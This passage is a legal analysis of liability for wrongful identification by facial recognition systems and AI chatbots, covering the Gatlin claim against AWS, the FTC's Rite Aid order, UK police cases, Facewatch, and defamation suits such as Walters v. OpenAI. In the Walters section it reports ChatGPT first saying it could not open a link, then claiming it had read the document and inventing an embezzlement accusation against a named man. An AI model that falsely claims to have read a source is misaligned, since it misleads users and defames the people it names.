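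A claim that AWS failed to warn looks weaker, because there were plenty of warnings. Amazon had published advice on thresholds. The mugshot system's manual specified high-quality images. Under the city's policy, face recognition results were "nonscientific" and officers were not to make them the sole basis for a decision.

Missouri courts normally presume that users would have heeded an adequate warning, which helps claimants. But in *Arnold v. Ingersoll-Rand* (1992), the state's Supreme Court said that a judge must first ask whether the user already had the information. If Shute knew that a match was only a lead, another warning from Amazon would have given him no new information.

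Gatlin could argue that the existing warnings were too vague. A detective would not learn from the word "nonscientific" that a search may return an innocent person four times in ten, or that the system can return a full list when the culprit isn't in the gallery. AWS, unlike Shute, had the means to calculate such figures. But the figures depend on the threshold and the gallery, which the programme chose, so AWS can say that only the programme could have given a warning specific enough to help.

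### A use that the contract forbade

ID Tech suggests that the restrictions in AWS's contract become the central question if courts treat the software as a product. The restrictions cannot bind Gatlin, who never agreed to them, but they bear on whether the software's use was "reasonably anticipated". Missouri courts count a misuse as anticipated if the maker could have foreseen it, so a customer's breach of the restrictions does not end the claim.

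AWS will argue that it did more than put a warning in a manual. It gave up a line of business, announced the decision publicly and wrote it into its terms, and a company is entitled to expect its customers to keep their agreements. Because there was an exception for missing people, AWS also could not simply cut off every public body. It does not routinely look at the pictures its customers store, which most of them would see as a reason to buy the service, so it could not tell a collection of mugshots from any other collection of faces.

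Gatlin will reply that the ban shows AWS anticipated police use. Amazon had sold Rekognition to police and defended it against the ACLU, then stopped because of concern about that use. Courts usually exclude evidence of safety measures that a company takes after an accident, so as not to discourage such measures, but this pause came before the arrest, so the rule should not protect AWS. Gatlin can also ask what AWS did after announcing the ban. It knew who paid each bill, and it could have written to its police customers or switched off face comparison for their accounts until they confirmed a permitted use.

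The case may depend on AWS's correspondence with the regional programme. If AWS's sales staff knew that the account ran a mugshot search, and the account stayed active after June 2020, the ban would barely help AWS and would prove that it recognised the danger. If the programme signed up later under a neutral description, AWS has a good defence, and a jury might well decide that it had done enough.

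That knowledge would also support an ordinary negligence claim, for which Gatlin would not have to show that Rekognition is a product. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother begged a Missouri gun shop not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one, and she killed her father with it. The state's Supreme Court let the mother sue the shop for supplying a dangerous thing to someone it had reason to think would misuse it. A court would have to extend that rule to cover an online service, and few officers are as obviously likely to misuse Rekognition as that buyer was to misuse a gun.

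Who ultimately pays may depend on the contract. Agreements like Amazon's usually require the customer to cover claims arising from its own use, so AWS could try to recover its losses from the regional programme. However, public bodies often lack the legal power to make such promises.

### The detectives' decisions

Even if the product was defective and the use foreseeable, AWS can argue that the detectives' later decisions were a superseding cause. Several facts support this argument. Shute chose Gatlin from several candidates, using an image his own manual warned against. Welle steered a brain-injured witness. In their complaint, the detectives told the court only that Gatlin "has been identified". Questioned in court by Gatlin's public defender, Brooke Lima, Shute said he did not consider this a reliable way to identify a suspect.

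The Osorio ruling in Kentucky gives AWS another argument. The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest on an uncorroborated match, ID Tech reported, so AWS can argue that a software company need not expect police officers to break the law. Missouri courts generally treat a third party's deliberate wrongdoing as more likely than carelessness to break the chain of causation. But the St. Louis detectives did seek corroboration through the lineup, and they may sincerely have believed they had it.

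Gatlin replies that the main danger of a loose match is that an officer will trust it too much. The Post cites a 2012 study led from University College London, in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when a computer had put the print at the top of its list. Gatlin's lawyer, Jack Waldron, told a local television station that police took the first image that came up and did no other investigation, and The Kansas City Defender repeats his account. The Post also found that 15 of 23 police departments with detailed records had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence, mostly against their own policies.

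That last finding dates from 2025, but a jury must ask what AWS could have foreseen by August 2021. By then the arrests of Williams, Oliver and Parks had been in the news, and Amazon had known since 2018 how its default setting performed on arrest photographs. This is probably enough to let a jury consider whether AWS was careless.

The lineup is a harder problem for Gatlin. A developer can foresee that an officer will show a witness a lookalike's photograph, but it is much less obvious that it should foresee an officer overriding a witness who had put that photograph aside. Gatlin might answer that Welle pressed Feldman because the software had already convinced Welle, but to show that he needs Welle's testimony or something close to it. Judge May described the detective as "sort of ... over zealous" to solve the crime, which suggests a motive unrelated to the software.

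Gatlin's case differs from that of Jason Vernau, who spent three days in custody in Miami in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The face search correctly identified Vernau as the man in the video, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer. Vernau had cashed a legitimate cheque for $1,500. No design change to the matching software could have prevented that mistake, so the developer would have had a complete defence to a product claim. In Gatlin's case, a search that returned nobody would have left Shute without a suspect.

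Even if Gatlin proved causation, he might recover little from AWS. In Missouri, a defendant less than 51% at fault generally pays only its own share of the damages, and a jury that watched the lineup video would probably put most of the fault on the detectives.

### Earlier suits against companies

Nijeer Parks's suit, *Parks v. McCormac*, named the mayor of Woodbridge, New Jersey, as a defendant. Police arrested Parks in 2019 although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man. The Post reports that Woodbridge settled for $300,000 in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement sets no precedent for claims against software suppliers. A supplier would also have had a stronger version of AWS's defence, because the police disregarded physical evidence they already had.

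In 2019 Ousmane Bah, a New York teenager, sued Apple for $1 billion after police charged him with thefts from its shops. He also sued Security Industry Specialists, the contractor that provided their security. MDCLC's *Teen Sues Apple Inc. Over False Theft Charges* notes that Apple denied using facial recognition to identify thieves. Bah said the thief had used his lost learner's permit, which had no photograph, so the shops' records attached his name to another man's face. If so, the original error was in the records. His claims were mainly about false accusations, such as defamation and malicious prosecution, which challenge what a company told the police. They did not require a court to decide whether a face-matching program was a defective product.

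In a newer federal suit in Colorado, Chrisanna Elser is suing the camera supplier Flock Safety along with two towns, a police sergeant and the police chief, on behalf of herself and other Coloradans whose plates Flock has logged. *Colorado Woman Sues Flock After Cameras Used in False Package-Theft Accusation* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the sergeant came to her door in September 2025 with a summons for stealing a parcel. He told her the case was "a lock", relying on Flock's number plate cameras, which had allegedly recorded her truck near the scene.

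Elser is suing for everyone whose plate was logged, which suggests a complaint about mass tracking, a claim she could win even if every camera worked perfectly. A defect claim would fit her facts badly. If the cameras read her plate correctly, the sergeant was wrong about what her truck's presence proved. Flock would then have an even stronger superseding-cause argument than AWS has, because Gatlin at least alleges that the software itself picked the wrong man.

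## Rite Aid and South Wales Police: the buyer's duty to test

AWS's best defence is that its customer controlled the photographs, the threshold and the officers. If a court accepts that defence, the next question is what the customer should have checked before using the software. A US regulator considered this question in its case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, and the Court of Appeal in Britain considered it in a case against South Wales Police. Both concluded that a buyer has to find out for itself how the software fails, but neither case led to compensation for anyone who was misidentified.

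### Thousands of false alerts

From at least 2012 until 2020, Rite Aid ran live facial recognition in hundreds of its shops, according to the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices). It did not tell customers and instructed staff not to tell them. The system compared everyone who came in with a watchlist of tens of thousands of people whom Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting or other offences. When a match scored above a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with its suppliers, staff received a phone alert with the camera image, the watchlist image and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

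Rite Aid's alerts generally left out the similarity score, though including it might not have helped much. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, recalls a Detroit skating rink that turned away a teenage girl who had never been there before, because its system identified her with "97%" confidence as someone who had been in a fight at the rink (Bedoya (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*).

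The FTC (2023) sued Rite Aid on 19 December 2023. Its complaint describes thousands of false matches that employees recorded between December 2019 and July 2020. Employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of the alerts, so the FTC looked for alerts that were unlikely or impossible on their face.

| Pattern in the alerts | Number | Why they were probably wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The shop was over 100 miles from the one that listed the person | Over 5,000 | Few shoplifters travel that far |
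| The same person appeared in distant places within a short time | Over 2,000 | Nobody could have made the journey |
| One picture set off alerts for five days | Over 900, in more than 130 shops | One person cannot visit that many |
| One picture from the Bronx set off alerts from May to July 2020 | Over 1,000 | More than 99% came from the Los Angeles area |

The Bronx picture was one entry on a list of tens of thousands, but it caused nearly 5% of all alerts in that period. There must therefore have been more than 20,000 alerts in under three months. Anyone reviewing them would have spotted the picture within days and could have deleted it in a moment.

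Many of the pictures were poor. Employees took stills from security footage, photographed driving licences and photographed video screens with their phones. Rite Aid's rules required even lighting, both ears visible, a neutral expression and no glasses, and its original supplier had warned that photo quality was extremely important. One employee told a supplier that most of the images were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst. Security staff nonetheless had instructions to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

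Employees acting on the results stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. They also called the police about a Black woman after an alert for a picture that staff described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Most entries had no name attached, so employees often couldn't check an alert by asking for a name. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where they were not.

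### What Rite Aid did not ask

Rite Aid did not ask its original supplier whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy. The contract should have prompted the question, because the supplier gave no warranty of accuracy and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. Rite Aid then ran a pilot in a few shops without counting the false alerts. When it changed suppliers, it again obtained no test results, and the new supplier's alerts showed only a "PROBABLE match" with advice to use discretion. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

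The disclaimer divides the risk between Rite Aid and its supplier. It is no defence against a shopper, who never agreed to it, but it would make it hard for Rite Aid to recover its losses from the supplier. Rite Aid should also have understood from the disclaimer that it could learn the error rate only by measuring it.

The FTC brought its case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The injuries here included humiliation, searches, and being turned out of a pharmacy without medicine. Shoppers could hardly avoid a system that Rite Aid was hiding from them. Rite Aid could have cited less theft as a benefit, but it had never measured how often the alerts were right.

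This theory avoids several of the problems that defeat individual claimants. The FTC did not have to show that the software was defective, that anyone at Rite Aid meant harm, or that a false alert had caused a specific shopper a specific financial loss. It alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm, which is similar to the claim it brings against companies that protect customers' data poorly. The federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, where the FTC sued Rite Aid, accepted that approach for data security in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). The FTC could bring a similar claim against a business like the Reno casino whose system flagged Jason Killinger.

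No judge ruled on whether the theory fits facial recognition, because Rite Aid settled. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations in court, but Alder, of the trade publication The HIPAA Journal, quotes a company statement saying it "fundamentally" disagreed with them. Rite Aid called the eight-year programme a pilot in a limited number of shops and said it had ended before the FTC began investigating.

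### The order

A judge signed the settlement on 23 February 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or online for five years. It also requires the company to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms derived from them.

The most useful part for other buyers is what Rite Aid must do if it returns to biometric surveillance of customers. It must test the system before using it and at least once a year afterwards, in conditions that closely match real use and with people who have agreed to take part. Each test must measure how often the output is wrong, by checking it against something other than the system, such as an identity document, and whether the error rate differs by race, sex, age or disability. Every month Rite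 Aid must remove any picture that has caused two or more wrong results, a rule that would have removed the Bronx picture almost at once. If the company lacks sound scientific evidence that the output is likely to be accurate, it must not use the system.

The order also requires Rite Aid to write into its contracts that suppliers will give it whatever it needs for its yearly risk assessment. That assessment includes a review of where the training data came from and how well it represents the shoppers. Rite Aid cannot contract with a supplier that refuses.

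The order binds only Rite Aid, but Bedoya called it a baseline for the rest of the industry, and someone suing another shop for negligence could cite it as evidence of what a careful buyer does. A judge would not have to agree, since a settlement sets no precedent, and the shop could argue that Rite Aid was an extreme case. That argument would be weaker if the shop had run no tests.

### Why the suppliers escaped and the shoppers got nothing

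The FTC did not charge or name the two suppliers, and it did not explain why. The most likely reason is that Rite Aid was in control. According to the FTC, the suppliers operated the technology on Rite Aid's behalf and at its direction, while Rite Aid chose the shops, wrote the instructions and supplied or commissioned the pictures.

The suppliers had also promised very little. The FTC's easiest case against a software company is usually for deception, which is hard to show if the company has made no claims about accuracy. A supplier therefore runs more risk by advertising its software's accuracy than by refusing to discuss it. In December 2024, the FTC accused a developer, IntelliVision, of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias, and IntelliVision settled.

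Lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation. A Rite Aid executive told one supplier that a picture uploaded that day had caused "dozens of false alerts". The picture carried an instruction to contact the police. A shopper suing the supplier for negligence could use that message to show that the supplier knew of the danger while still running the system.

Shoppers received no money from the FTC's case. The FTC asked only for an injunction because the Supreme Court had held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision it was using does not allow refunds. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act. A shopper could still have brought a state-law claim, for example for false imprisonment or defamation, but Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, so the shopper would have had to seek payment alongside its other creditors. Bedoya described the settlement as the strongest possible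 given the evidence and the "legal posture". Rite Aid went bankrupt again in 2025 and closed its remaining shops that year, leaving none where the testing duties could apply.

### Bridges and the supplier's secret

South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges's face twice in Cardiff, on 21 December 2017 and at a protest on 27 March 2018, but the software never misidentified him. The live system, AFR Locate, deleted any face that did not match its watchlist, according to the court's summary (barnoldlaw's *Biometrics and automated facial recognition* (2020)). Bridges was not on the list. He argued that the scanning itself was unlawful, lost in the High Court in 2019 and won in the Court of Appeal on 11 August 2020.

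He won partly on privacy grounds, because the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. For buyers, the relevant part of the ruling concerns the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. Public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. Parliament created the earlier version of this duty after the inquiry into how London's police had handled the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. It required authorities to look for discrimination in advance, whereas the law had previously acted only against people who could be shown to have discriminated.

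In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, the Court of Appeal listed what the duty requires. An authority must consider the matter rigorously and with an open mind, must keep doing so, and cannot delegate the task. It must also obtain any information it needs but lacks.

South Wales Police had two ways of looking for bias, and neither worked. One was to check whether the training photographs included enough people from each group. The supplier was NEC, whose algorithm Michigan also used in the Robert Williams search. An NEC employee testified that the photographs included similar numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but the company would not release the details because it regarded them as commercially confidential. Bridges's expert, the biometrics researcher Anil Jain, said that without those details neither he nor the police could assess the software for bias.

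The other way was to study the force's own results. An officer had analysed the alerts by sex and ethnicity, but the system had deleted the data of everyone who did not set off an alert. This protected passers-by, but it also removed the figures needed to compare error rates between groups. Suppose the system wrongly flags 20 women and 20 men in a year. If 100,000 of each walked past the cameras, the error rates are the same. If 50,000 women and 200,000 men did, the rate for women is four times as high.

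The court accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable but held that a supplier's refusal to disclose information does not discharge the police's own duty. In *Bridges v South Wales Police PSED reflections*, Goulding (2021), a lawyer at Liberty, the civil liberties group that supported Bridges, concludes that an authority cannot rely on a lack of evidence. The force also argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it, but this did not satisfy the court, partly because people are bad at identifying strangers. The Law Gazette reports that the force had breached the duty before and during both deployments and was still breaching it.

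The ruling was about process. The judges did not find that the software was biased, and an authority that has investigated properly decides for itself how much weight to give its findings. Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, highlights the court's point that the duty is not trivial, because good process tends to produce better decisions and makes authorities accountable whatever the outcome.

A police force can test software without seeing the training data. It can put volunteers on a watchlist, have them and others walk past the cameras, and count the mistakes for each demographic group. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran a test of this kind on NEC's software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at stricter thresholds, but at looser ones the software wrongly flagged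 Black people more often. A buyer can act on such a finding because it sets the threshold.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, read the Bridges case as requiring the government, rather than the person affected, to test a government algorithm. This helps people like Bridges, who could never have run such a test. An American suing over a defective product, like Christopher Gatlin, has to pay for one.

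The ruling is of limited use to a misidentified person. Shops do not owe this duty unless they are carrying out public functions, and under section 156 of the same Act, a breach does not entitle anyone to sue for damages. Bridges won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. Someone who wants compensation needs a different claim, such as false imprisonment or a breach of human rights or data protection law.

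### Thompson and the Metropolitan Police

Shaun Thompson, a community worker who tries to keep young Londoners away from violence, received compensation. On 23 February 2024, live facial recognition near London Bridge matched him with his brother, who was on the Metropolitan Police's watchlist and on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. According to Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that supported his case, says he was held for over 20 minutes although he had shown several identity documents.

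Testing would probably not have prevented this match. Brothers look alike, and a threshold strict enough to separate them would miss many of the people on the list. But the police could control their response, and they should have settled the matter in a minute or two by checking the identity documents that filled the man's wallet.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the group's director, sued in May 2024. The police asked for time to review their policy, conceded that parts of it were unclear, and published a new one that September. In December 2024 the two sides agreed to end the original claims, with a payment of an undisclosed amount to Thompson. Because they settled, as in Detroit, no judge decided whether the stop was lawful.

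The claimants then challenged the new policy and lost on 21 April 2026. The judges decided only whether the policy left officers so much discretion that their decisions would be arbitrary, and they thought it did not. The police may now use the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be. The policy also has rules on who can go on a watchlist. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) contrasts these rules with the policy in Bridges's case, which had no clear criteria for where the cameras could be used or who could go on a watchlist.

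Thompson and Carlo did not rely on the equality duty, so the police never had to show the court what testing they had done. They also did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate. The judges said the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted" (Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*). The narrow framing left significant questions unanswered (Page, 2026, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*), and another claimant could still raise them.

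Thompson said he would try to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for it. No ruling on an appeal appears to be public. The scale of scanning is growing, and the group says the Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited five forces' use of the technology and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part (Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*).

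### Facewatch: a supplier with its own watchlist

Rite Aid could have argued with its suppliers about who was responsible for what. Responsibility is harder to divide with Facewatch, a British company that both sells live facial recognition to shops and runs the national watchlist they share. When one shop reports a suspected thief, other shops can receive an alert when that person walks in. One guard's mistake can therefore trigger alerts about an innocent person in shops across the country, and Facewatch cannot say, as AWS might, that the customer alone was responsible for the list.

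The ICO investigated Facewatch and told the company in February 2022 that it had breached data protection law. In its closing letter, the ICO (2023) listed breaches of the rules on lawfulness, transparency, limits to the use and storage of data, biometric and criminal-offence data, and children's rights. Facewatch made changes in response, the details of which are redacted, and the ICO decided against regulatory action. A headline in the trade magazine Police Professional, *Facewatch facial recognition system fully compliant with data protection legislation, says ICO*, goes further than the letter, in which the ICO wrote that action was "not required in this case" and that it would look again if anyone reported further incidents.

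The ICO's list of breaches does not include the separate rule in data protection law that personal data must be accurate, so the letter does not show how often Facewatch identifies the wrong person.

Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) mentions 21 innocent people who had contacted the group within a year after shops wrongly flagged them. In one probably typical case, security staff asked Ian Clayton, 67, to leave a branch of Home Bargains while he was shopping in February 2026, according to Carroll's *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

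Facewatch claims that its technology is 99.98% accurate, and it sent shops more than 50,000 alerts in April 2026. If the claim means that 99.98% of alerts are right, about ten people were wrongly flagged that month. If it means that the software handles 99.98% of scanned faces correctly, the number of errors depends on how many faces it scanned. Ten million scans would produce 2,000 errors, which would be 4% of the 50,000 alerts if all of them were false alerts. A shop that takes its duty to test seriously would first ask Facewatch which meaning is correct.

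Neither figure would cover people who should never have been on the list. A former security guard told the Guardian that shops had added innocent people for "malicious reasons". The software would match these people's faces correctly, so finding the false accusations would require checking the evidence behind each entry, which an accuracy test does not do.

No British court appears to have ruled on a false Facewatch alert. Data protection law gives a claimant a promising route because it allows compensation for distress and does not require proof that the software was defective. Its rule on shared responsibility also helps claimants. If a shop and Facewatch both decided how to use someone's data and were both responsible for the same harm, the claimant can recover the full amount from either, and the two companies can settle their shares afterwards. Britain kept this rule from European Union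 law, which now places further duties on deployers.

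## Walters v. OpenAI: a chatbot accuses the wrong man

When a shop wrongly adds someone to Facewatch's list, a human being has made the accusation, but a chatbot can link someone to a crime without any list, photograph or accuser. Chatbots run on foundation models, which write by predicting the next words from patterns in their training text. When a model lacks a fact, it may produce a plausible false one, which researchers call a hallucination.

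Most people harmed this way have sued for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. According to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a client guide from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, an American claimant must prove a false statement of fact about the claimant, publication to a third party, fault by the publisher, and harm. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, in Gwinnett County, Georgia. Nobody disputed that the statement about him was false, but in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

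### A summary of a document ChatGPT could not open

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) is one side's account, but it quotes the chat logs and the witnesses' testimony. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights news site, pasted passages from the complaint in a new lawsuit into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat, had sued the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl then opened a new chat, pasted only the complaint's web address, and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not retrieve documents.

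Riehl pasted the address again with no other text. This time ChatGPT produced a summary describing a treasurer and chief financial officer accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl gave the address once more and asked "can you read this". ChatGPT answered yes and now named the defendant as Mark Walters. Riehl then asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT wrote one.

Riehl had been friends with Walters for more than ten years and knew that Walters had never managed the foundation's money. He searched the web for the accusation and found nothing, and the case number ChatGPT had supplied belonged to an unrelated case. The head of the foundation told him the story was "completely made up". Within about ninety minutes Riehl had concluded that it was false, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts, and ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation.

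### Why OpenAI won

Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output to state "actual facts" about Walters. Riehl had received a warning that ChatGPT could not open the link. The lawsuit was filed after the model's training data ended in September 2021. OpenAI's terms of use and a line under the text box warned of inaccurate information about people. Riehl had seen "flat-out fictional" answers before and had the real complaint to check the output against. Cason also held that the output could not be defamatory because Riehl did not believe it.

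However, OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its brief that Riehl testified he had at one point suspected that ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. A reader who had never met Walters might have continued to suspect this.

The weight Cason gave the warnings matters to other claimants because chatbots commonly carry them. The law professor Eric Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that suits like this are pointless if disclaimers are enough to defeat them. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, says the ruling has the benefit of rewarding companies for admitting their products' flaws. But a permanent disclaimer under a text box doesn't show which answers are wrong. ChatGPT's first reply, that it could not open the link, was a much better warning because it concerned the answer Riehl was about to get.

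Walters also failed to prove fault. The ordinary standard in defamation is negligence, which compares the publisher with a reasonable publisher of similar skill and experience. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025), he offered no evidence of what that standard required or how OpenAI had fallen short of it. He also did not rebut OpenAI's expert, Jules White, who described the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations as industry-leading. White called it "nearly impossible" to foresee and prevent every such error, and he thought it infeasible for a developer to check answers as the model writes them.

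Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would invent facts. Cason rejected this because it would make a developer liable for every error however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. She seems right, but an expert for Walters could have made a narrower argument from the logs. ChatGPT's first reply was correct, and the later ones claimed to describe a document that the software could not open. Experts can test whether a reasonable developer would have stopped a product without internet access from claiming to have read a web page, and requiring that would not make developers liable for every error. Goldman also points out that a standard based on industry practice favours OpenAI, because the leading company largely sets the practice.

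As a public figure, Walters also had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI acted with what US law calls actual malice, meaning that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the output before Riehl read it, and plaintiffs will almost always lack such evidence the first time a hallucination appears.

Walters testified that he had suffered no harm, and he told friends that the case had brought him huge media attention. Georgia does not allow punitive damages unless the claimant has first asked for a correction, which Walters had not done. Courts can sometimes presume damages without proof of loss, but presumed damages also required actual malice here because the subject was a matter of public concern.

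### Claimants whose readers believed the answer

Several other claimants have had stronger factual cases than Walters. Two of them, Wolf River Electric and Ashley MacIsaac, sued over AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above Google's search results.

| Case | What the output stated | Harm claimed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | He had embezzled from a foundation | None | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
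| Battle v. Microsoft (Maryland) | He was a convicted terrorist | Damage to reputation | Sent to private arbitration in October 2024 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | The state's attorney general had sued it | $110 million to $210 million | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | He had committed sexual assaults and other crimes | $15 million, largely for distress | Google's request for dismissal refused in July 2026 |
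| MacIsaac v. Google (Ontario) | He was on the sex offender registry | $1.5 million (Canadian) | Withdrawn in July 2026 |

Battle's case is closest to a false face match, because the crime was real but someone else committed it. Microsoft's Bing summarised the life of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, then wrote "however" and gave the prison sentence of Jeffrey Battle, a different man who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war on the United States. The case went to arbitration, so Quinn Emanuel expects it to produce no published guidance.

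Wolf River, a solar panel installer, alleges that customers saw the false summary and cancelled. One of them ended a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive told him the accusation was untrue. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the company also alleges that none of the pages the Overview cited contained the accusation. Readers would naturally assume that the cited pages supported the text. Wolf River appears to be a private claimant, so it may only have to prove negligence. Its difficulty is the size of its claim. The cancelled contracts it has documented total hundreds of thousands of dollars, less than 1% of its lowest estimate of the loss. No ruling on the merits appears to be public.

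Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, learned of his false record in December 2025. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports that the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted him with an AI Overview and cancelled his concert, though it later apologised. The First Nation acted on the accusation before checking it, as detectives have done with face matches. The case would have been a good test of whether Google's warnings protect it when the reader is neither an expert nor a friend of the person accused, but MacIsaac filed a notice ending the suit on 29 July 2026, 105.9 The Region (2026) reported.

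### When the company had already been told

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he warned two companies about false statements before he sued them. He alleged that Meta's chatbot had falsely tied him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He and Meta settled that case in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Robert Starbuck's claim against Google. Her opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly produced between August and October 2025, including accusations of rape and a shooting conviction. Starbuck had complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024. A Google employee who tried to help him told him that she had failed and had resigned. Google's legal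 department then received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The earliest of the 22 statements dates from 14 August.

That order of events matters because courts normally judge a publisher's fault at the moment of publication. A newspaper usually receives a complaint after the article has gone out, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a letter that arrives in July can show what the company knew when its software repeated the accusation in August. Starbuck will still have to trace that knowledge to the people responsible for the output. Adams was willing to assume for now that those people might include the legal department.

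Google relied on Walters, and Adams explained why it did not control her decision. Cason had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, whereas a Delaware complaint survives if success is merely possible. Adams could not weigh Google's disclaimers because she had no evidence of what they said or who had seen them. Delaware also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, so one of the reasons Walters lost would not apply there.

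Some of Starbuck's allegations look unlikely to survive the next stage. He relies on answers from Google's own AI to claim that the false statements reached 2,843,917 users and that Google had engineered its AI to harm people like him. A chatbot does not ordinarily have records of other people's conversations, so the figure may well be another hallucination. Starbuck also describes two people who asked him about what they had read. They would be far better evidence, but his lawyer acknowledged that naming them may be a problem. Walters had reached the same point in January 2024, when the court refused to dismiss his case (brief to the Gwinnett County Superior Court, 2025). He lost on the evidence sixteen months later.

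Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. A developer can't delete a false statement from a model as if it were a stored sentence, but it can block particular output. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the names of several people, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false statement. Blocking a name is crude because it affects everyone who shares the name, but it weakens any claim that a developer can do nothing after a complaint.

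### German courts and the company's own words

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich went further than Adams and held Google directly responsible for false statements in an AI Overview. Two publishing companies had searched for one of their names with the German word for a fraud scheme, and the overview described subscription traps and invoices for services, such as directory listings, after phone calls that never took place. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

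PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* explains the court's reasoning. The Overview arranged material into its own structured answer, and some of its claims appeared in none of the pages it cited. Google alone controlled the algorithms. German courts give ordinary search engines some protection because nobody could use the internet without them, but people can manage without AI summaries. If Google were only an intermediary, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, because no human had written the accusation.

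Google pointed to its label and source links, but the Munich court said that a casual reader takes an Overview as a complete answer and has no reason to check the links. The Georgia court had instead considered how a reader with Riehl's knowledge would understand the output. The publishers had also complained to Google twice, and a similar answer still appeared on 10 February. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that Google will appeal.

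Other German courts have taken a similar view. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, to stop spreading a false statement about the campaign group Campact through Grok's account on the social network X. Grok had claimed that taxpayers fund the group, according to Heise's *LG Hamburg*. The same month, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false Overview, but it rejected a claim by plastic surgeons because it found the text accurate when read as a whole.

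These claimants won orders to stop, which German law allows without proof of fault. Damages generally require fault, and an order against repeating an accusation does little for someone who has already been jailed because of it.

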